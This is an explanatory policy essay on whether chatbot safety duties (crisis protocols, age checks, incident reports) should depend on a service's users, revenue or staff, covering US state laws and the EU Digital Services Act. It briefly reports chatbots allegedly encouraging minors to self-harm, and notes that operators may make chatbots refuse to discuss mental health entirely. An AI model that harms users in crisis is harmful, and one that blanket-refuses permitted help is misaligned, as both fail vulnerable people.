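# Should chatbot safety duties depend on the size of the service? User-count, revenue and deployment thresholds compared

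## Chatbot safety duties and the ways a law can measure size

A consumer chatbot is a computer program that the public can talk to in ordinary language, by typing or by voice. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answers questions, drafts letters and writes software. Others are companion chatbots, which can sustain a social or emotional relationship with a user over many conversations.

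US legislators began passing chatbot laws in 2025. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) links their interest to cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged children and teenagers to harm themselves. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states with broadly similar laws by June 2026. Hawaii's governor has since signed a twelfth, which *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists as enacted.

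Lawmakers disagree on whether a service's size should matter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, with no minimum number of users, revenue or staff. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a general law on online services, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that group in August 2026.

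A firm with a dozen employees cannot spend as much on safety as a firm with thousands, which is a reason to make duties depend on size. But a person who tells a chatbot about wanting to die is in the same danger whether the app has a thousand users or a hundred million. Whether a duty should depend on size may differ from one duty to the next, and it also depends on how legislators measure size.

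### From model to user

Several parties can be involved in one chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model, the program that turns an input into an output, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. A developer trains the model, and sometimes a downstream developer adapts it or builds a product around it. The operator makes the chatbot available to the public, and the user talks to it. One company can fill every role except user, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The operator of a small companion app may instead rent a model from a developer and supply only the character, the memory and the screen design.

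The state laws place the duties on the operator, whoever built the model. According to Eichen and Leong, five of them (Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) expressly free the developer from liability when another firm builds a noncompliant product on its model. Connecticut's law excludes upstream developers to the extent that they do not determine the use, interface or setting. But Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that companies which license a chatbot from a supplier may have limited visibility into its design and limited control over what it can do. Such an operator can add a filter and a crisis message, but the underlying behaviour comes from training done by another company.

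The distinction between general assistants and companions is also not always clear. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted the general-use models ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. But statutory definitions vary, and some depend on what a chatbot can do, so a companion law can also cover a general assistant.

An open-weight model changes the chain itself. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its responses. Many developers guard them and let outsiders reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them, and anyone can then download the model and run it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA set out in 2024 what follows from publication:

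- Other people can customise the model for far less than the cost of training one. They can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and pass the altered version on.
- The developer can neither see what downloaders do with the model nor take it back. The company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.
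- The model can run on the user's own computer. This protects confidential data, and it also means that no company is in a position to notice misuse.

Someone who runs such a model at home may be both its operator and its user, with no company in the operator's role.

### What the duties require

Three duties recur in the debate about size: the crisis protocol, age assurance and the incident report.

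A crisis protocol is an operator's procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. The California Legislature barred operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the details on its website.

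Detecting distress is harder than showing a referral notice, because people in distress often speak indirectly. A user may write about being a burden to everyone and never mention suicide. California and four other states require operators to use evidence-based methods, and Eichen and Leong believe this rules out simple keyword filtering in practice. Connecticut and Oregon go further and require operators to draw on clinical best practice when a user returns to the subject after a first referral. These duties mean that software, and perhaps staff, must examine what users write. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that operators may end up analysing and storing sensitive mental health information, in tension with their privacy law obligations.

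A large operator can do much more than the minimum. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes working with more than 170 mental health experts, training the model to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, and matching crisis resources to the user's location. Adults can also nominate a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious safety concern. Size matters here because this review requires staff to be available to read flagged conversations, while a hotline notice does not.

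Age assurance covers any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms an exact age from documents, from estimation, which approximates an age range. The state laws ask for very different amounts of it:

- California's law contains no duty to check. Its protections for minors apply once the operator knows that a user is a minor.
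- Colorado requires operators to estimate or obtain the age of all users by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods.
- Georgia requires a check only before a user reaches features that can generate sexually explicit content.
- A New York bill that passed the legislature in 2026 would require a check before an operator offers a broad set of companion-style features, and a user's own statement of age would not suffice. At least one method would have to work without a government ID or leave the user anonymous to the operator.

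App stores may take over some of the work of checking ages. Several states have considered or passed laws under which app stores collect users' ages and send them to app developers. Eichen and Leong note that a developer who receives this information will count as knowing the user's age. A small operator might then not need to buy an age-checking service, although these laws don't help with chatbots that people open in a web browser.

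An incident report is a notice to an authority, or a public record, of a harm or near-harm linked to a service. A full report describes what happened in a particular event, who was affected and how the operator responded. Much of the reporting required by state chatbot laws is less detailed. From 1 July 2027, California requires each operator to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year how many crisis referrals it issued and what protocols it has, without including personal information about users. Colorado, Hawaii and Rhode Island also require annual reports to the state that include the number of referrals.

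A yearly count takes little work to produce once the detection system exists, but it is hard to interpret. An operator with a sensitive detector will report more referrals than one with the same users and a poor detector, and neither count shows whether anyone was harmed. A law with a "reporting" duty does not necessarily give the authorities an account of individual cases.

### Measures of size

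Legislators can use at least six measures to separate large services from small ones. The economic arguments address how well each measure tracks harm, but the more basic problem is whether anyone can get reliable figures for these measures.

**Monthly active users** are the number of different people who use a service in a month. *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) found that each company defined the term slightly differently. Facebook counted registered users who had logged in and visited within 30 days, while Twitter also included people who arrived through registered third-party applications. Most such figures are unaudited, and each company decides how to treat bots. The count also depends on which parts of a service are included. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million average monthly recipients in the EU for the six months to 30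 September 2026, but covers only ChatGPT's search features. Counting users by state is also difficult because a service often cannot tell which side of a state border a user is on.

**Registered accounts** are easier to count, since the operator holds the list. The total includes spam accounts, bots and people who signed up and never came back. It leaves out anyone who uses a chatbot without registering.

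**Revenue**, or turnover in European usage, is the money a company takes in over a year. It is the most dependable number on the list for public companies, which publish audited figures, but private companies generally don't. Revenue usually covers the whole company, not just the service being regulated. Goldman and Miers give the example of a newspaper that looks large because of its journalism, even if hardly anybody uses its comments section. A retailer with a small companion app would raise the same problem.

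**Staff** numbers are easy to track and report, but online services can add users without adding employees in proportion, and they can contract out labour-intensive work such as content moderation. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs one of the world's most popular websites, had about 250 employees and 120 contractors in April 2021.

**Units sold** is the number of copies of a product that customers have bought. This measure suits a chatbot inside a toy or a speaker, where the maker may have no contact with the customer after the sale. It is of little use for a subscription app, and of no use for a model that people download for free.

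**Kind of deployment** is a category based on who can use the chatbot (the general public, the employees of one firm, or a household) and for what purpose. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) identifies bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona that define a chatbot by whether the general public can access it and exclude internal business tools.

Legislators can also combine measures. Goldman and Miers recommend that a duty apply only when a service exceeds every measure in the rule, such as both users and revenue, so that one misleading figure cannot trigger it. They would also average monthly users over at least twelve months, because a single viral success can briefly inflate the count. Requiring several conditions reduces the number of services that a law covers by mistake, but it increases the number that the law wrongly exempts, which may be the more serious error for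 a crisis protocol.

### What a threshold does

A threshold is a number at which a legal duty begins or ends, and the same number can have different effects depending on where it appears in the law.

A size threshold can exempt the smallest services. Services below it have no duties under the law, or none under the part that contains the exemption. Bills in Utah and Nebraska had this effect in early 2026. Gluck and Fryc describe the bills' "covered chatbot" as one with human-like responses, likely access by minors and at least one million monthly active users. A chatbot with 900,000 monthly active users would have fallen outside that definition, no matter how many of them were children. Lawyers often call an exemption for the smallest firms, products or harms *de minimis*.

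A size threshold can add duties for the largest services on top of the basic duties that every service owes. The DSA's threshold of 45 million EU users works this way. When the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT was already subject to the general obligations for search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Designation added a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being, and gave OpenAI four months to comply. Popular assistants can fall below the threshold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, concluded that its EU figure for the six months to 31 October 2025 was well under 45 million.

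A threshold can also trigger only one duty. Legislators might require a crisis protocol of every operator and an independent audit only of those above a certain revenue. This option might have been useful in California. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an early draft of the state's companion chatbot law required third-party audits of operators, and that legislators removed the requirement before enactment. A revenue trigger would have let them require audits of some operators instead of all or none. Triggers can also be based on something other than size, as in Georgia, where the age check depends on what a feature can generate.

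People who argue about "exempting small services" often mean different things. One objection to a full exemption is that it could let a small companion app ignore suicidal users, but this objection doesn't apply to a rule that requires only large companies to pay for an audit.

### Three services for comparison

Three invented services make it easier to see how particular rules would work.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
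|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | General assistant | Companion app | Open-weight model on a home computer |
| Who runs it | A large company | A firm with 12 staff | One person |
| Users | 150 million a month in the EU | 2 million a month worldwide | The owner and five friends |
| Yearly revenue | Billions of euros | €3 million | None |

Service A is large by any measure. Its EU audience is more than three times the DSA threshold and of the same order of magnitude as the audience OpenAI reports for ChatGPT search.

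Service B is the difficult case because it is a small business by staff and revenue, yet it holds personal conversations with 2 million people a month. It has about 167,000 users for each member of staff and earns €1.50 a year from each user. Of its monthly users, 600,000 are in the EU, 200,000 in the UK, 500,000 in the US and 700,000 elsewhere. Its EU audience is just over 1 per cent of the DSA's threshold of 45 million. A threshold of one million monthly users would cover the service if the law counted users worldwide, but not if it counted only those in the US.

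Service C has six users, no revenue and no employees. Its owner runs a downloaded model on a home computer and gave five friends access. Almost any numerical exemption would cover it. Where a law has no numerical threshold, as in California, the service's duties depend on whether giving friends access to a model on a home computer counts as making a chatbot platform available to them.

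## Economic arguments for and against lighter duties for small services

The main economic reason for exempting small firms from a rule is that part of the cost of complying is the same for every firm, however many customers it has. The law professor Steven Bradford expressed this argument mathematically in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). Bradford considered a rule whose benefits exceed its costs when it covers every firm, and asked whether exempting the smallest firms would increase the net benefit.

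The fixed costs of complying with a rule include working out what it requires, designing forms and setting up a monitoring system. A firm that hires five people a year needs the same form as one that hires five hundred. Other costs, such as the half hour it takes to fill in the form for each new employee, grow with the amount of business, and so do almost all the benefits. A minimum wage law does far more good at a company with a thousand workers than at one with five. Most of the studies Bradford reviewed found that larger firms pay less to comply in proportion to their size, although Trebbi and Zhang later found that the burden, as a share of wages, was heaviest at firms with about 500 employees.

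### The break-even size

Users are the natural unit for a chatbot. Let F be the fixed cost of a duty in dollars a year, v the yearly cost for each user, and h the value of the harm that the duty prevents for each user in a year. For a service with n users, the duty costs F + vn and yields a benefit of hn. The benefit is larger than the cost when

n > F / (h − v)

Suppose a duty has a fixed cost of $50,000 a year and h exceeds v by $0.50 (both figures are invented). The break-even size is then 100,000 users. A service with 20,000 users would pay $50,000 in fixed costs for $10,000 of benefit, net of the cost per user. For Service B, the companion app with 2 million monthly users, the net gain would be $950,000. If h is no greater than v, no service is large enough to break even.

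The same formula can be applied to the Utah and Nebraska bills, whose definition began at one million monthly users. That is the break-even size for a duty with a fixed cost of $500,000 a year if the net benefit is $0.50 per user. If the fixed cost were $50,000, one million users would be the break-even size only if the net benefit were $0.05 per user.

Bradford conceded that benefits are much harder to measure than costs. But h can be large for a duty meant to prevent deaths, even if deaths are very rare. Suppose a crisis protocol prevents one death a year for every million users, and legislators value preventing a death at $10 million. Then h is $10. With a cost per user of $0.50 and the same fixed cost of $50,000, the break-even size is about 5,300 users.

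Shared tools lower the break-even size by reducing the fixed cost, F. Bradford mentions standardised pension plans, which specialist firms sold to small employers for less than individually designed ones. A software supplier could likewise build one distress detector and sell it to hundreds of chatbot operators. If this cut the fixed cost from $50,000 to $5,000, the break-even size in the first example would fall from 100,000 users to 10,000. In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska also concluded that cheaper and easier compliance would typically raise the net benefit of regulating small firms, partly because more of them would comply.

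Exemptions also cost money to run, because the regulator has to police the exemption as well as the rule, and firms have to find out whether they qualify. Bradford therefore supports an exemption only where it saves more than it costs to run. If counting users and settling disputes costs $10,000 a year for each small service, the exemption is worthwhile only below 80,000 users, rather than 100,000. If shared tools have already reduced the fixed cost to $5,000, no exemption is worthwhile, because even a service with no users would save less than the $10,000 cost of running the exemption.

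Legislators can also lighten the duty for small services instead of removing it. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modelled rules that are lighter for smaller firms. They found that where compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, such tiers may, under certain circumstances, make some people better off than a uniform rule would and nobody worse off. According to Bradford, they also warned that lighter rules can keep inefficient small firms in business and give bigger firms a reason to shrink.

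Bradford illustrates tiered requirements with accessibility rules for new buildings. Every building might need Braille signs, while medium-sized and large buildings would also need flashing alarm lights, and only large buildings would need lifts. Each requirement has its own fixed cost and therefore its own break-even size.

### Applying the formula to the three duties

The parts of a crisis protocol can also differ in cost. An operator writes the referral notice once and can show it for almost nothing. A detector costs more, but the operator can buy one. Human review is harder for a small firm because it cannot hire a fraction of a person. Bradford makes the same point about a rule requiring a portable toilet for every 50 workers, since a firm with one worker cannot install a fiftieth of a toilet. An operator that needs a trained reviewer on duty at all hours must pay several people, even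 if only one conversation a week needs attention. Several reviewers would be a large number for Service B, which has 12 staff. The economic argument therefore supports requiring a notice and a detector at almost any size, but human review only above a threshold, unless small operators can share reviewers.

Age assurance may have a low fixed cost if a supplier charges for each check. But the operator has to check every user, while the benefit goes to children. If a check costs $0.50 and 5 per cent of users are children, the benefit to each child has to exceed $10 to justify the cost. If the benefit is smaller, the duty costs more than it is worth at services of every size, and exempting small ones would not fix that. The number of children would be a better measure of size here than the number of users, but an operator can't count children without some form of age assurance.

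The cost per user should also include the burden of age checks on adults. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a US technology policy think tank, opposes age checks for all users, partly because ID checks force people to disclose their identities and some adults have no government ID. ITIF would instead have device makers offer a "child flag" that parents set once and that apps with age-restricted content must check for. Reading a signal from the device should be cheap even for a firm of Service B's size. But the flag is optional, so it would protect only the children whose parents switch it on.

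Once a service has a detector, counting its crisis referrals each year adds almost no cost. Incident reports cost nothing until an incident occurs, so a service with few users will usually file few. But the benefit of these reports does not fit Bradford's assumption that benefits grow with the size of the regulated firm. If fifty apps rent the same model, one small operator's report of a dangerous response could protect the users of all fifty. This is a reason to require incident reports from small operators even where the break-even formula, applied only to their own users, would exempt them.

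### Unequal risks and users who move

The worked examples assume that every user faces the same risk whatever the size of the service. Bradford considers two challenges to this assumption, from the law professor Richard Pierce, who argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation aims to prevent, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who blamed big business. On either view, some exemption is still efficient if the cost of running it is ignored, because a tiny firm bears the full fixed cost of compliance and produces almost no benefit. But the right threshold changes with the risk. If the net benefit per user on small apps were $2 instead of $0.50, the break-even size would be 25,000 users. Finding where chatbots fall between these views requires measuring the risk per user on small and large services.

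Lawsuits deter small firms less, which is one reason to expect more risk from them. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that small firms often lack the money to pay damages and have less reputation to lose. Economists commonly justify regulation on these grounds, yet small firms are often exempt from it.

A service's size can also differ from its owner's. The Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* described research that found fewer workplace deaths at small companies' sites than at medium-sized companies' sites of the same size. A user-count threshold would treat an independent companion app the same as an equally popular one from a large technology company, although their safeguards could be very different.

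Bradford's formula also treats each service's number of users as fixed. In Kaplow's model, by contrast, firms respond to the threshold by changing how much they produce, and the exemption shifts harmful activity towards exempt firms. Kaplow found that the best exemption can be none at all, however expensive compliance is. This is because a firm just large enough to be undecided between complying and shrinking earns the same profit either way. If a slightly higher threshold leads it to shrink, it saves nothing, and the only change for society is in the amount of harm. Brock and Evans avoided part of this problem by assuming that the government can see how efficient each firm is, which regulators generally can't.

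Users move to other services when a law makes the one they use less convenient. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), by researchers at New York University, reports that after Louisiana and other US states required pornography sites to check ages, some users hid their location and others switched to sites that ignored the law. Non-compliant sites also gained many British visitors in the month after similar UK rules took effect. An exempt chatbot, unlike those sites, would be obeying the law, but users who switched to it would still avoid the check.

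If 1 per cent of Service A's 150 million users left to avoid an age check, sixteen apps could take all 1.5 million of them and each still have fewer than 100,000 users. Crisis protocols would probably drive fewer users to small apps, because teenagers see an age check when they arrive, but few users will know whether an app has a distress detector until it responds to something they have written.

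Bradford does not accept that the risk of driving small firms out of business is a sufficient reason to exempt them. In one of Bradford's examples, five firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 per firm, so the rule costs more than it yields if they stay separate. But if they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350, and the total cost of 400 would yield a benefit of 450. The cost of merging includes any loss of competition. Even if the cheapest response for some firms is to close, the rule should apply as long as its total cost is below its benefit. A companion app that cannot afford a basic crisis protocol may be worth less to its users than the harm it risks.

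### Equal protection and limited enforcement

Suppose two fifteen-year-olds tell their chatbots they want to die, one on an app with 20,000 users and the other on an app with 20 million. The formula assigns the same value to protecting each of them, but it can still exempt the smaller app because too few other people share the fixed cost. The rights-based objection is that a child's claim to care doesn't depend on how many other customers a company has. The child on the smaller app has not agreed to less protection and probably doesn't know how many people use it.

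International human rights standards support this objection. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply the responsibility to respect human rights to every enterprise regardless of size, and the commentary notes that some small firms have severe effects on people. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 16* (2013) calls on states to ensure that all businesses meet their responsibilities to children, whose injuries may be lifelong and irreversible. In 2021 the committee added that the best interests of "every child" should be a primary consideration in regulating the digital environment. It acknowledged in 2013 that no binding international instrument set out the human rights responsibilities of businesses, so these standards guide legislators more than they bind operators.

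The Guiding Principles let firms meet their responsibilities in different ways, depending on their size and the severity of their impacts. A small operator could use a purchased detector and a hotline notice, while a large one could also employ reviewers. This would look much like a tiered rule, except that every service would have at least the lowest tier of duties.

The argument that $50,000 could protect more children if spent elsewhere is weak when the money is an operator's, since an exempt operator can keep it. The argument is stronger for a regulator's budget, because an investigator who spends three months on Service B cannot spend them on Service A, which has 75 times as many users. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2010), argued that bigger organisations are also easier to monitor and punish, which can justify stricter rules for them.

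A regulator with a limited budget has reason to investigate some services before others, but it can do that under a law that covers every service and still act on a complaint about a small app. Economic theory doesn't always favour concentrating on the largest firms. Garvie and Keeler modelled a pollution regulator with limited resources and found that it would usually devote a larger share of them to firms with higher clean-up costs. If small chatbot operators find compliance more expensive, a regulator might have to watch them more closely.

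Rarely enforcing duties against small services carries some of the same risks as formally exempting them. Kaplow cites evidence that US production shifted towards small plants that inspectors seldom visited, and that the shift contributed to worse air quality. Conscientious small operators would also pay for safeguards that their careless competitors skip.

### Matching the measure to the reason

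Goldman and Miers give three reasons for regulating internet services by size. Larger services may cause more harm, compliance costs may keep new competitors out, and it may seem unfair to treat very unequal firms alike, much as progressive taxes take a larger share from richer people. They conclude that no single measure suits all these aims. Bradford advises choosing a measure that rises with the benefits of the rule, or a convenient proxy that closely tracks that measure. For chatbots, the main difficulty is that the best measures of harm are weak evidence of a firm's ability to pay.

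| Measure | As a guide to harm | As a guide to ability to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active users | Good, if risk per user is similar across services | Poor, because a free app can be popular and earn little |
| Registered accounts | Weaker, because many accounts are inactive or fake | Poor |
| Page views or messages | Better than users where some people use a chatbot far more than others | Poor |
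| Revenue | Poor for free services | Fairly good, although revenue is not profit |
| Staff | Poor, because software can serve more users without more staff | Partial, because it omits contractors |
| Market capitalisation | Poor | Partial, because it reflects expected profits |
| Age of the company | Poor | Poor |

Market capitalisation is the total value of a company's shares. It can change quickly as investors revise their forecasts, and private companies have no market price. Goldman and Miers note that a fast-growing newcomer can be worth more than a large, established company.

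People who mainly want to help new competitors tend to favor basing relief on company age. ITIF's *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018) recommends focusing relief on businesses less than two years old, because ITIF regards general exemptions for small firms as a subsidy to less productive ones. The EU's copyright directive gives lighter treatment to content-sharing services less than three years old with revenue below €10 million. Goldman and Miers object that a new company spun out of an existing one can be huge, while a family business can stay small for decades. Age is an especially poor basis for exempting a chatbot from a crisis protocol, because the developer of a new app has had the least time to find its faults.

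Goldman and Miers recommend combining measures, averaging user numbers, and giving a service time to comply after it first crosses a threshold. Without this phase-in period, a growing service has to pay for compliance in advance, and the money is wasted if it never reaches the threshold. The delay makes sense for an independent audit, but delaying a crisis protocol could leave a newly popular app without one just as its audience is growing fastest.

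The Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency Act, a 2021 bill in the US Congress, would have imposed duties on internet services with both at least one million monthly visitors and at least $50 million in revenue. Under a chatbot law with the same test, Service B would be exempt because its revenue is below $50 million, even if the law counted all 2 million of its users.

### Whether good rules should cover everyone

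Goldman and Miers are sceptical of size thresholds, even well-drafted ones. They argue that a good policy should apply to firms of every size, and that legislators should drop a bad one instead of imposing it only on large firms. In *New Essay*, Goldman (2021) wrote more cautiously that good policies "maybe should apply to everyone". Pierce had similarly argued that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Bradford replied that a rule can pass this test and still do more good with an exemption. For example, requiring every service to employ crisis reviewers might save enough lives on large services to justify the total cost, but a rule that exempted the smallest apps might save nearly as many lives at much lower cost.

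Goldman and Miers (Miers worked at Google at the time) were writing about Section 230, the US law under which websites are typically not liable for what other people post. Several bills would have taken this immunity away from large services. Immunity protects a service from being sued over other people's words, whereas a chatbot safety duty such as a crisis protocol requires the operator to do something. A chatbot also generates its own responses instead of hosting other people's posts. The comparison is closer when someone posts a chatbot's output on social media. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, UK law treats AI-generated material that users share on such services as user-generated content.

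The concern about legal costs also applies well to chatbots. Courts often dismiss Section 230 cases before the parties have to exchange evidence, a stage that can bring the cost of a case above $100,000. A size test would give the parties another fact to dispute. In a chatbot case, a family could spend months arguing about how an operator counted its users before a court considered what the chatbot had told their child.

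Goldman and Miers also predicted that large services without immunity would remove too much lawful material, because they cannot judge millions of posts perfectly. Chatbot operators face a similar temptation, since a small firm's cheapest way to avoid a harmful answer about suicide may be to make its chatbot refuse to discuss mental health at all. ITIF warns that vague duties to prevent harm could have this effect, but supports requirements to refer users in crisis to help. A duty to show a referral and continue safely would give a small operator less reason to end the conversation.

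## The EU Digital Services Act: staff, turnover and 45 million users

Besides setting a threshold of 45 million users, the Digital Services Act exempts firms with few staff and low turnover from some of its duties. But the Act covers only "intermediary services", which carry or store information that other people supply, and a service's duties also depend on what kind of intermediary it is. EU legislators defined these categories in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot writes most of what its users read, so even one with an enormous audience can be hard to classify under the Act.

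### Duties for every intermediary and host

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has four layers of duties, and a service must meet the duties of every layer it falls into.

| Layer | Services in it | Effect of size | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intermediaries | Those that transmit or store what users supply | Micro and small firms need not publish yearly moderation reports | Points of contact, clear terms |
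| Hosts | Those that store information at a user's request | None on the main duties | Handling notices of illegal content, reporting suspected threats to life |
| Online platforms | Hosts that also make users' information public | Micro and small firms are exempt | Protecting minors, handling complaints |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Those with at least 45 million average monthly EU users | Small firms get no exemption | Risk assessment, mitigation, independent audit |

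Intermediaries of any size must give users a point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools, so a chatbot alone is not enough. OpenAI gives EU users an AI chat interface and a telephone number. Services of any size that mainly target children, or that mainly children use, must also explain their terms in a way children can understand.

A chatbot that keeps users' files and past messages could be a host for that material, though not for the replies it generates. Hosts of every size must let people report illegal content. Under the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles), they should also act without delay when a notice concerns a threat to life or safety.

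Article 18 also requires hosting services to tell law enforcement promptly about a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If an employee reads a message in which a user plans to stab a relative, the firm must report it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring incident reports from small operators, but the report goes to the police rather than to a regulator who could warn other apps built on the same model.

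Article 18 is a poor substitute for a crisis protocol. Its duty to report suspected crimes would not ordinarily cover a user's plan for suicide, which is not usually evidence of a crime. Where the duty does apply, it requires a report to the police, not a referral to a helpline. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so an operator without a distress detector may never learn of anything it would have to report.

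### Online platforms and the exemption for small firms

A host becomes an online platform when it makes users' information available, at their request, to a potentially unlimited number of people. A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit this definition. A companion app comes closer if its users can design characters and publish them for strangers to talk to. Even then, the app may fall outside the definition if publishing is a minor feature that cannot technically work without the main service.

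Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from most platform duties, and Article 29 exempts them from the additional duties of online marketplaces. Under the EU's standard definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a yearly turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A firm with 60 staff is therefore too large for the exemptions, however little it earns. Goldman and Miers, by contrast, would regulate a service only if it exceeded every threshold in the rule.

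The definition counts linked companies together, which makes it harder for a large technology company to gain the exemption by putting its companion app in a small subsidiary. A firm that outgrows the definition keeps the exemption for another 12 months, unless its platform is very large. Goldman and Miers recommend this kind of phase-in period, but it also delays duties that protect children.

Those duties are in Article 28. EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors* summarises the article as requiring platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and prohibiting those platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses a minor's personal data. Small firms are exempt from the part of the Act that contains Article 28.

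The recitals justify the exemption as a way to avoid disproportionate burdens. That reason is stronger for some platform duties than for others. A complaints system needs people to run it, so a small firm would pay more per user. The advertising ban only requires a firm not to show certain ads, which a small firm can do about as easily as a large one. By the break-even test, a duty with almost no fixed cost should therefore have a very low size threshold, if any.

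Extending Article 28 to small firms would not necessarily make them pay for age assurance. The recitals state that the duty should not encourage platforms to collect users' ages before they use the service, and suggest safe default settings as one way to comply. A small companion app could turn on such settings for everyone.

### The reason for 45 million

The 45 million threshold is 10 per cent of the EU's population. According to the recitals, a service with that reach can cause societal risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller platforms, because it influences public debate, trade and how people get information. The Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, or roughly 22 million people. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

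This reasoning fits elections and disinformation better than it fits a user's private crisis. A false story can do more damage when a tenth of the population sees it, because voters influence one another and share a government. Harm from private conversations rises steadily with the number of users, with no obvious jump at 45 million.

The threshold also applies to users across the EU as a whole, not in each country. A companion app used only in the Netherlands, but by everyone there, would have about 18 million users and remain far below the top tier.

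The Act required an early review of the threshold. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found it "well calibrated" to capture services that may cause systemic harm. The Commission noted that it had designated more services than it originally expected, ranging from social media to app stores and pornography sites, and that the threshold had quickly caught two new online marketplaces, Shein and Temu. This evidence shows that the threshold catches many kinds of large service, but not that a service with 40 million users poses less risk to each of them than one with 50 million. A fuller evaluation of the Act is due by 17 November 2027, and the Commission expects that generative AI may force it to reconsider whether the legal categories are adequate.

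### How the Act counts users

The Act calls users "active recipients", a term that includes anyone who sees information on a platform, even without an account, a click or a purchase. For a search engine, the count includes people who view information on its interface but not the owners of the websites it indexes. A person who uses both the website and the app should count once where possible. Companies may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking, and the Act does not require them to track individuals to make the count more accurate.

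Platforms and search engines must publish a six-month average of their monthly users at least twice a year. Small platforms are exempt but must give the authorities a figure on request, while search engines must publish whatever their size.

Averaging delays the response to real growth. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT search averaged 11.2 million monthly EU users in one six-month period and 41.3 million in the next, which ended on 31 March 2025. With growth that fast, the service had probably passed 45 million in the final months while its average was still below the threshold. The twelve-month average that Goldman and Miers recommend would have lagged further.

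The figures come mainly from the companies. The European Commission publishes them in its list of designated services with a warning that it has not necessarily accepted each company's method, and some entries show how much the method matters:

- LinkedIn reported 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. One person can make many visits, so nobody can add the two numbers to get a total of people.
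- Pornhub appears as "above 45" million and Stripchat, another pornography site, as "below 45", both on the Commission's own determination.
- Zalando, a fashion retailer, has a monthly average of 74.5 million for retail but 26.8 million for third-party content.

The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025 after the site fell below the user threshold, and the top-tier duties lapsed four months later. The Commission continued to scrutinise the site, opening proceedings on the day it ended the designation and issuing preliminary findings in March 2026.

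Zalando is the most relevant case for chatbots because, like them, it mixes an activity the Act covers with one it does not. It sells both its own goods and those of outside sellers, but only the outside sellers' material makes it a platform. The narrower of its two figures is well below 45 million. Zalando asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation, but the court upheld the designation on 3 September 2025 in case T-348/23. A mixed service can therefore belong in the top tier even if its own count for the regulated part is below the threshold.

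### Why legal class matters as much as size

A chatbot could belong to several of the Act's classes or to none. It may be a host if users upload files, a platform if it publishes characters that users have made, and a search engine if it searches the web. If it only generates replies, it may not be an intermediary, in which case the Act does not apply to it. Only platforms and search engines can be in the top tier, so a chatbot that is neither would stay outside it even with 200 million EU users.

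The speed of designation also depends on how easily a service fits a class. Shein reported 108 million EU users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it in April. OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT search in October 2025, but its designation took until the end of August 2026. Both were far above the threshold, but Shein was recognisably an online marketplace, while the Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was.

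How a chatbot is deployed can change its classification under the Act, even when the technology is similar. Agence Europe quoted a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website on request. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, as Grok is inside X. X is already designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok under that designation. A new chatbot can therefore come under top-tier supervision through its host service before it has built its own audience.

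### The designation of ChatGPT

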